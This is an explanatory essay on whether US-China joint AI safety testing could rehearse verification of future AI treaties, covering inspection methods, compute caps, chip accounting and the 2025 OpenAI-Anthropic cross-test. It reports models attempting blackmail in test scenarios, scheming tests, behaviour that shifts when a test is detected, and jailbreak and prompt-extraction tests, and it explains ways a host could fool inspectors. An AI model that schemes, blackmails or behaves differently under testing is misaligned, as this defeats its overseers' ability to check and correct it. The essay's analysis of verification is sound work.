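# Joint safety testing as rehearsal for verifying future international AI agreements

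## What is the claim that joint testing now would prepare for verification later?

In joint safety testing, two or more organisations test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, either by working together or by testing each other's models. A few governments already do it. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that examine advanced models for their governments, has published three joint exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classified every institute's role in them and found no later exercise. The United States did not take part in the third. China has been absent from the start, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

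Some researchers want American and Chinese companies to start testing each other's models, a form of joint testing called cross-testing. One reason is that an outsider may catch a danger that the developer missed. Another is that the practice might help the two governments check each other's compliance with a later treaty.

Suppose that in 2026 an American and a Chinese developer test each other's newest models for the ability to break into computer networks without human help. Each company gives a few of the other's staff access for two weeks. The lawyers argue over what the visitors may write down. Halfway through, the teams find that they have been using different definitions of a successful break-in, and they spend three days resolving the difference. In 2031, the two governments sign an agreement that bars companies in either country from releasing a model that can carry out such a break-in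 on its own.

A limit like this is a red line, meaning an ability or behaviour that the parties agree no AI system may have or show. Once it is in force, each government will want evidence that the other is keeping to it, and getting that evidence is called verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contrasts verification with relying on trust alone. It also treats well-resourced states as the main threat to international agreements, whereas a domestic regulator mostly worries about companies.

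The two-week company test in 2026 was a rehearsal if it helps inspectors do better work in 2031. A rehearsal is an exercise in which people practise verification before anyone has a binding duty to accept it. Transfer means applying what they learned in the exercise to real verification.

### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the claim has five premises.

1. The United States and China may at some point agree to limit some kind of AI.
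2. That agreement will need checking, because neither side will take the other's word.
3. Checking takes skills that are slow to build.
4. Cross-testing between developers builds some of those skills.
5. The skills last until an agreement needs them.

Therefore cross-testing now would make a later agreement easier to verify.

The first premise is only that an agreement is possible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. They made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. The draft shows that such an agreement can be written, but it is weak evidence that either government would sign it.

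The usual argument for verification, given in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is that a state that holds back alone may fall behind, so it may refuse to hold back unless it can trust its rivals to do the same. That seems right for limits that put a state at a disadvantage, but less clearly so for limits that each side would keep anyway. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. An understanding of that sort may never need verification, in which case joint testing would have nothing to prepare for.

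The evidence that verification skills are slow to build comes mostly from nuclear history. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Belfield that similar institutions for AI may take "years or decades". But these timelines are for building institutions, and some of the nuclear decades were surely spent on diplomacy. We can't infer from them how long it would take to train a competent team of AI inspectors once two governments wanted one, and it could take only a year.

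The most doubtful step in the argument is that cross-testing builds the right skills, because an exercise between willing companies may differ too much from a state inspection for its lessons to transfer. It is also hard to say whether the skills would last, since staff change jobs and a test that works on the models of 2026 may be useless on those of 2031.

All the premises have to hold, so doubts about them compound. Even if an agreement would need checking and the skills are slow to build, three other premises are uncertain. If there is a 30% chance of an agreement within ten years, a 50% chance that cross-testing teaches inspectors something useful, and a 50% chance that the lesson survives until then, the probability that the rehearsal helps is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. These numbers are invented, and someone more hopeful could easily triple the result. A chance in that range might justify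 a few weeks of staff time on a test that two companies wanted to run anyway, but it would be a poor reason, taken alone, for a company to open a closely guarded model to a rival.

### Procedures, people and familiarity

Supporters expect procedures, trained personnel, and familiarity between the two sides to carry over from a joint test to later verification. These need separate treatment because a test could easily produce one without the others.

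Procedures are the easiest to picture. They include rules on what visitors may see and copy, the order of the tests, how to record which model the testers examined, and what happens when the two sides disagree about a result. Good evidence of transfer would be a later inspection protocol that reuses clauses from an earlier test, a second exercise that takes the parties far less time to negotiate than the first, or a new team that could run the exercise from the documents alone, while a published report declaring the exercise a success would be very weak evidence.

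One way to check whether joint testing prepares people for verification is to see whether those who tested a rival's model, or hosted a rival's testers, later join inspection teams or help draft the rules. A more direct way is to hide a violation in a practice model and compare how often experienced and inexperienced teams find it.

Governments may need the help of company testers. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* says much of the key expertise is outside government, in AI companies, universities and safety organisations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap on both sides, with several American bodies vying for control of a voluntary and incomplete evaluation process and Beijing lacking a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Company testers could fill part of that gap for an inspectorate,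 but only if the governments hire them, borrow them or at least ask their advice.

Familiarity, a vaguer benefit, means knowing how the other side works, which requests will alarm it, and whom to call when a result looks odd. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related argument about governments, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A May 2024 meeting in Geneva illustrates what can happen without that habit. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

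Familiarity is also different from trust. A team that has spent two weeks with a rival's engineers might trust them less afterwards and be better prepared for verification as a result. Participants' praise for joint testing is therefore poor evidence that it prepares them. Better evidence would be a record of disputes showing that pairs of organisations with a history of joint tests settle ambiguous findings faster than pairs without one.

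The three would probably last for different lengths of time. A document lasts for decades, even if its contents become outdated, but familiarity is lost when the particular people who have it leave.

### Who has made the claim

The five-step argument above is reconstructed from parts found in different published proposals. These proposals have other main purposes and contain little about the step from company cross-tests to treaty inspection.

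An early, related idea appears in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which lists red-teaming exercises for international verification among its directions for future research. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking something to find its weak points. The same list includes actions countries could take right away, before any ambitious treaty.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, come closer to this claim. They compared four areas of safety research by asking how far cooperation in each could advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. They found that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals. They open with the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists practised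 measuring each other's nuclear tests, and they credit it with helping arms control. Other parts of the paper give the claim less support. They warn that evaluating models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, which a red line might well cover, involves sensitive information that could leak to the partner. Their example of a joint testing exercise also comes from the American and British institutes, whose countries are allies.

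The most recent statement is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and how the two countries might do verification research that both would trust. Shih, Song and colleagues present this as preparation for more capable systems that may call for more ambitious arrangements. However, their proposal covers verification research in general, which is much broader than companies testing each other's models.

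Engineers make a similar case for hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (August 2026) describes pilot systems for checking claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference and not training", where inference means running a finished model. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes failures along with successes. Both companies build this equipment, so they stand to gain from demand for it. Their rehearsals also test only machines and don't involve a rival state.

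Other writers favour cooperation on testing for reasons unrelated to rehearsal. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, wants joint work on evaluation partly because both countries already pay for the same experiments. The Center for American Progress has proposed five goals for talks on pacing AI development, one of which is a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing. Preparing for verification seems to be mostly a supporting reason inside wider proposals, so few people have had to defend it in detail.

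### Dong Ting: machinery before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the fullest case for starting early. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) thinks the two countries should cooperate before they rebuild trust, although people often suggest the opposite order. During the Cold War, the two sides practised arms control without first trusting each other. They used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

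Dong traces the present deadlock to distrust on both sides. Beijing sees an evaluation system that American companies built around their own closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from an open pledge of safety that no outsider can verify. More goodwill would not resolve either complaint, so Dong asks for technical measures that reduce the need for it: third-party tests that others can repeat, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that can confirm an event without revealing anything about the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require.

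Dong acknowledges that where to place red lines will remain contentious. Dong also notes that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so past arms control offers only limited guidance and a single certificate would prove little.

The essay supports the rehearsal claim on timing. If verification machinery has to come first, then waiting for a treaty before practising is a mistake. The essay gives less support to cross-testing, because Dong wants independent third parties to run the tests, and a rival developer is hardly independent. The Cold War examples also differ in whether they required consent. A country can monitor another from a satellite or with a seismometer on its own soil without asking permission, but an on-site inspection needs the host's consent, as does a test of a closed model. Those checks require some political willingness before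 the machinery can be used.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose nearly the opposite order. They want the official talks to stay a modest exchange of methods, and to discuss red lines only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Still, both camps would begin with testing, though they disagree about its purpose. Dong sees it as the first piece of a verification system, while MacCarthy and Schonander value it for its own sake and warn against aiming at a binding treaty.

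### Where the two governments stand in December 2026

Official talks between the US and China on AI are at an early stage. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

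At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments committed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

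Testing first appeared in official statements on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The firmest result was an understanding, described by Bessent the next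 day, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work in practice. Xinhua's account of the meeting and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention neither model testing nor verification. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

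The nearest thing to official support for joint testing is Bessent's sentence about best practices, but it describes something much smaller. Exchanging practices means that each side explains how it tests its own models, which officials can do with slides and without access to the other side's systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests discussing only broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchange looks too risky. Talks like these could give the two sides a common vocabulary, and perhaps common definitions of the kind the imaginary testers spent three days on. They would not give either side practice in hosting an inspector, protecting secrets during a visit or arguing over a finding that embarrasses the host.

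Cross-testing would require access to the other country's models, which is the most politically difficult part. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the company's Claude Mythos model, and that as of July 2026 the US government restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. They want Chinese access to American models kept off the agenda. Americans have little difficulty getting access to Chinese models, because Chinese developers release most of them openly. An American company can download and test these models without asking permission, but it learns nothing about working with a host that way.

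## What would inspectors of an AI agreement have to check?

The imaginary treaty of 2031 bars companies from releasing a model that can break into computer networks on its own. To check compliance, an inspector would need to know whether a model counts as released if only the company's own staff use it, and how many networks it must break into, in how many tries, to fall under the ban. The inspector would also need a way to confirm that the company has shown all of its models.

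Negotiators have to break the commitment down into checkable claims, which are narrow factual statements that evidence can support or refute. For this treaty the claims might be:

- The company's list of released models is complete.
- The copy that inspectors test is the one that customers use.
- In 100 attempts on agreed practice networks, that copy gets in fewer than five times without human help.

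Testing a model can show whether the claim about practice networks is true. It can't show that the list is complete, and it gives only weak evidence about which copy customers use.

Negotiators can also choose the wrong claims to check. A model that breaks in four times out of 100 would comply, but might still be very useful to a patient attacker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats choosing the right threshold as a separate problem from verifying that a model scored below it.

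### A cap on training computation

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and a treaty could cap that number. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many.

The draft also covers smaller training runs. Before starting any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the host must report it and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A technical body can then ask for snapshots of the partly trained model, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² operations need no approval.

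These rules would be easy to evade if a company could train models on chips that nobody watches. The draft therefore bans clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster of exactly that size, running at half its peak speed, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is a good barrier to the forbidden runs. But the same cluster would reach 10²² operations in only two weeks, so the limit would do little to prevent unreported smaller runs.

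Inspectors would have to check chips, code, data and snapshots, mostly inside data centres. The host would want to hide nearly all of it, because the code and data contain the methods that give a developer its lead, and the same building may also be used for confidential work for customers or the military.

Inspectors would learn little about how much computation went into a model by testing the finished model's abilities. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained in 2031 could match one from 2027 with 1/81 of the computation.

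The same trend makes a fixed cap a poor guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses caps as a stand-in for a better rule, which might require international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a particular model is safe). The science of AI safety is too undeveloped for anyone to describe such a rule in detail.

To verify a cap, inspectors would also have to show that nobody in the country has trained anything larger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. Finding one illegal run would disprove the claim, but even a hundred clean inspections would not prove it, because a run could have taken place in a data centre that nobody visited.

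### A ban on a dangerous ability

Joint testing looks most useful for checking a rule against models that can break into networks. Inspectors would give the model a practice network and watch what it does. They could work at the developer's offices or on a sealed computer elsewhere, and they could come from the other government or from a neutral body. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a host may more readily trust a neutral body not to steal its secrets, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

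The host would want to protect the model's weights, and probably the test result too, since a detailed score would show a rival how good the host's hacking tools are. The inspectors would want to keep the test questions secret, because a host that saw them in advance could train the model to pass without making it any safer.

Inspectors can only test models they know about, so even perfect tests would not catch a model that the host does not disclose. Checks on public products would miss a model that a state uses privately, for example to run cyberattacks or a large disinformation campaign. This gap matters much more if the treaty bans having such a model at all than if it bans only public release.

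### Safeguards on deployed models

Suppose the treaty instead lets companies release models with hacking abilities, provided a filter blocks requests for help with break-ins. Inspectors might then have to check that every request passes through the filter, that the filter stops 99% of an agreed set of attacks, and that the company hasn't weakened it since the last inspection.

Inspectors can check some of this from outside, because anyone with an ordinary account can try to get past a public model's filter without the host's consent. To learn whether the filter covers every customer, inspectors would need evidence from the data centres that serve the model, such as a sample of real requests and records of which model and which filter handled them. Amodo gives a similar example of a checkable claim, which is that particular chips are running a specific model that has passed certain tests.

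Here the host has to consider its users' privacy as well as its own secrets. It would also want to hide the filter's exact rules, because an attacker who knew them could write requests that get past it.

A two-week test can show how well the filter worked during those two weeks, but the duty applies all year. A test also can't easily show why a safeguard failed. If a model helps with a break-in, the original safeguard may have been too weak, or someone may have removed it with further training. Only the removal looks like cheating, but inspectors might see the same behaviour in both cases.

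A duty to keep the filter in place would have little effect on open models, because anyone can run a copy without the filter once the developer publishes the weights. Chinese developers release most of their models openly, so this kind of commitment would constrain the two countries unequally unless it also covered what developers must do before publishing the weights.

### How can a host let inspectors in and keep its secrets?

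All three commitments would put inspectors close to things the host wants to protect. Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors see enough to reach a finding while the host protects its secrets. In its simplest form, the host escorts inspectors and keeps some doors locked. In nuclear arms control, host representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors read code and data under supervision, the facility logs what they look at, and nobody may take data or storage devices away. These rules would make it hard to steal a model's weights, which are far too large to memorise, but would do less to protect a clever training method, which might be short enough for an inspector to remember.

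A stricter arrangement keeps the inspectors away from the secrets. A Lawfare article describes how the host could run an agreed program on its private data and show the inspector only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines one way to do this with a shared computer. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, so it can trust the result. The host controls the room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information comes out. The host loads its model, the inspectors load their test, and the machine reports whether the model passed.

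A pass or fail result is one bit of information, so a thousand results would reveal at most a thousand bits. That is far too little to copy a model with a trillion weights, but it might be enough to reveal a short fact about how the host built it.

Inspectors who see only the final verdict can't design new tests around odd results, as good testers do. But every intermediate result they see could leak confidential information. One compromise is to give inspectors a fixed amount of information beyond the verdict. Another is to have an AI system do the exploratory testing and then wipe its memory, which would require both sides to trust the AI system.

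Inspectors can practise some of these checks in joint tests. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using hardware security features. A test in which the host gives visitors only an ordinary user account would give them very little of this practice.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to verify a claim: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They appear, from their names, to differ in where the evidence comes from. Oversight relies on people, such as an inspector who reads training code or an employee who reports a violation. Proof relies on mathematics, as in the cryptographic proofs that Dong asks for. Infrastructure means the chips, meters and network equipment that can record what a data centre did.

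A host might claim that an approved filter handled every request last month. An inspector could combine three checks, so that a host that wanted to cheat would have to get past all of them. The inspector could interview the engineers who run the filter, but they might lie. A cryptographic proof could tie each declared reply to the approved filter, but it would not cover replies that the host left out. A device on the network could catch traffic that went around the filter, as long as nobody had tampered with the device.

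Joint testing fits best under oversight, since people from one organisation examine another's model. It also improves on companies' reports about their own models, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) does not consider a replacement for external checks. But a joint test can be done without cryptographic proof or equipment in a data centre. Shih and colleagues note that some of the mechanisms they discuss are more mature than others.

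### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* goes further into the engineering. In its scheme, organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips must declare, in confidence, what chips they have and what they ran on them. The inspectors then have four questions to answer:

- Did the declared work really happen as described?
- Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules?
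- Did the declared data centres also do work that nobody declared?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

A model test helps inspectors check whether declared models follow the rules. The other three questions are about whether the declaration is accurate and complete.

The scheme has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the AI chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The layers are largely independent, so a host that defeats one might still get caught by another.

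The layers that depend on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology. They work because large AI projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI's public credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and Google's for Gemini list 1,254. To protect whistleblowers, a treaty could require all relevant staff to regularly visit an office the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. A state that used a small, loyal team could still avoid detection, and small teams will be able to do more as AI takes over more of the development work.

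Security features inside chips could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but current ones are not secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Engineers often can't fix such flaws after the chips are made. Replacing four million top-end chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world has many more than four million.

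### Counting chips and accounting for their time

To account for AI chips, inspectors would first have to find them. They could follow random samples of new chips from the factory to the data centre and then to destruction, using serial numbers, cameras and site visits. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them using company records, electricity use and informants.

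Inspectors then have to check what the chips were used for. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. It declares that the chips spent the whole period answering users' requests, which took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, that work would take about 9 million chip-hours. The remaining 1 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret training run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the cap in the draft agreement.

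But if the chips actually worked at 45% of peak speed, the declared work would account for all 10 million hours, so an error of five percentage points in the assumed speed could make an innocent company look guilty. Real chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of peak speed, depending on the work. Power meters can narrow the range, though the relation between electricity use and computation is complicated. Chip accounting could probably reveal a data centre that spent half its time on secret work, but it is much less suited to finding a small secret run inside a very large one.

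### Network taps and repeated calculations

A network tap is a device that copies some of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors compare the copy with what the declared work should have produced. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples. The most informative taps would sit between individual chips, but installing them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would capture less. When *Verifying International Agreements on AI* came out in July 2025, nobody had a complete method for using the captured data to establish that a cluster ran only the declared program.

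Recomputation means repeating part of the work. During training, the host saves regular snapshots of the model. The inspectors pick two consecutive snapshots at random, load the earlier one onto a computer they trust, and repeat the training between them. If the result is close to the later snapshot, that part of the training record is probably genuine. For a model already in use, inspectors can rerun a sample of requests and compare the replies.

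If the host faked 1% of the stretches in a training record, checking 300 of them at random would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. Random checks are much less likely to catch a host that joins the records of two real training runs and presents them as one, because only the join is false. In a record of 10,000 stretches, 300 random checks would find the join just 3% of the time. Inspectors would also need a test that takes little enough compute to run on the whole record, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

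The host could also run malicious code, such as a program that switches to a safer model whenever it receives a question about safety. This would fool a model test as well. Researchers have proposed defences against many such tricks but have run few experiments on those defences, and no theory yet rules out new tricks.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design that combines network taps with recomputation. Each side provides a computer that it trusts, and the two sides compare the results. In the forum version, the host must commit to its records before the inspectors choose which samples to check, so it can't alter only the parts they ask for. The checks run on machines with no outside connection.

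These technical methods are all some way from being ready for a treaty. Most of the research problems behind them were getting little or no attention in early 2025, and companies have only recently begun to try out equipment. The draft agreement therefore starts with inspectors stationed at data centres and adds chip-based monitoring later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that substantial preparation could eventually reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. It recommends building an incomplete system early so that states can fill the gaps once they have the political will.

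Some agreements might not be achievable even with good hardware. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a workable scheme for data centres but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Those obstacles could make it hard to turn the November 2026 understanding about human involvement in military operations into something inspectors could check.

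### Which part of this does a model test practise?

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of spotting a banned ability in a declared model, a 60% chance of noticing secret work in a known data centre, and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A violator free to choose among these would build the hidden data centre and face a 20% chance of being caught. Improving the model test from 95% to 99% would not change that chance.

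These numbers are invented, and they leave out cost. A hidden data centre is expensive, while openly selling a banned model would be cheap if nobody tested it, so model tests at least block the cheaper way to cheat. Tests also matter more under a modest agreement. If the two countries promised only to test certain named models before release, inspectors would not need to search for hidden data centres, and a joint test would let them practise much of the job.

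Testing would be a small part of inspectors' work under a broader agreement. The table assumes an ordinary joint test, in which visitors examine a model's behaviour but don't inspect the data centre.

| What inspectors check | Commitment | Main evidence | Does a model test practise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared model lacks the banned ability | Ability ban | Behaviour in agreed tests | Directly |
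| Safeguards hold up against attack | Safeguard duty | Attempts to get past them | Directly |
| The tested model is the one in use | Ability ban, safeguard duty | Records from the data centre, recomputation | Partly: testers record which model they received |
| Safeguards stay in place all year | Safeguard duty | Records of live use, repeat tests | Partly: only if testers come back |
| A declared training run stayed under the cap | Training cap | Code, data, snapshots, recomputation | Not at all |
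| Known data centres did no undeclared work | All three, if they cover private use | Chip-hours, power use, network taps | Not at all |
| No hidden data centres exist | All three, if they cover private use | Chip tracking, staff reports, intelligence | Not at all |

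## What have joint tests of AI models practised so far?

Two groups have run joint tests of AI models and published accounts of them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, in what appears to be the only cross-test between leading developers so far. Government institutes have tested models together since 2024. All the participants came from countries on friendly terms with one another.

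### OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published their findings simultaneously in late August (Techzine, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, 2025). By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic's tests did not cover (Engadget, *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*).

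OpenAI's testers used a public API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests. That is a sensible way to find out what a model might do, but the testers were not examining quite the same system that customers used. An inspector checking whether a product's safeguards work would need the host to leave them on.

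OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Obeying the operator.** In one test, the model's hidden instructions contained a password, and testers tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000.
- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts written to get forbidden help out of a model. Testers put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguises. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.
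- **Made-up facts.** With web search switched off, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more and got more wrong.
- **Scheming**, which here covers lying, cheating on a task and underperforming on purpose. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

The jailbreak scores came from an automatic grader. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria, and the grader marked the answer as a failure. OpenAI's correction favoured the company it was testing, but an inspector from a hostile state might have less reason to look for such errors.

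A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes a different approach, in which Anthropic had AI agents hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Its staff also built fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. An AI investigator then ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. Every model tried blackmail in at least some scenarios.

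Each company published a result that favoured its rival. Anthropic found that its own Opus 4 behaved worse than OpenAI's o3 on most measures, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at putting the operator's instructions first. This is mild evidence that rivals can test each other honestly, at least when little depends on the result.

Both companies also acknowledged that their comparisons were rough. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have been better at exposing those models' weaknesses. OpenAI's models also accept developer messages, a type of instruction that the Claude models lack. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding a developer message raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75. OpenAI left this message out of the main comparison to be fair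 to Anthropic, so it tested its own models without a protection that customers can use.

Some of Anthropic's tests require the tester to write the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outsiders do. Most of its tests also used a text format that went against OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models look worse than they are. Anthropic also relied heavily on its own Claude models to score the results. In a treaty dispute, a host could use any of these points to reject an unwelcome finding. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes Anthropic's team as writing that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature".

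The exchange gave little practice in procedure. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought more standardised software would make another round easier. Its report sets out no rules on what testers could keep or what the host could do if it disagreed with a score.

Access also depended on goodwill. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, noted that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access over alleged misuse, even as the two companies cooperated on safety. A company may cut off a customer, but a treaty inspector would need access that the host can't withdraw during a dispute.

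### The contract they did not sign

In 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a more formal arrangement, a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. The Information reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, and a Chinese news brief relaying that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would promise not to retain the other's data.

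The deal would have given no deeper access than in 2025, but its binding contract was new and would have made it a better rehearsal than the tests themselves. Lawyers would have had to write down who may do what, and what happens if someone breaks the terms. The promise about data raises a problem that treaty inspectors would also face, because they need records to support a finding, while the host wants them to leave with nothing. It would be useful to know whether the lawyers found a good compromise, but neither company has published the draft.

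Nobody outside the companies seems to know why the deal failed. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's account that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, who writes for investors, offers some guesses. A rival would learn where the model breaks and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also make it harder for a company to defend itself in court if it released the model anyway and someone got hurt. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous".

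These guesses are reasonable, but the same risks existed in 2025, when the companies went ahead. Perhaps a binding contract made the lawyers take the risks more seriously, or the reason may have been more mundane, such as staff time. Two American companies that had already tested each other's models once did not manage to sign a modest agreement to do it again, and an American and a Chinese company would have more to negotiate.

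### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

US competition law limits what rival companies may agree among themselves. On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action, Buist v. Anthropic, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Such an agreement would breach section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order.

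The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and argue the talk of waivers shows the companies knew the legal risk.

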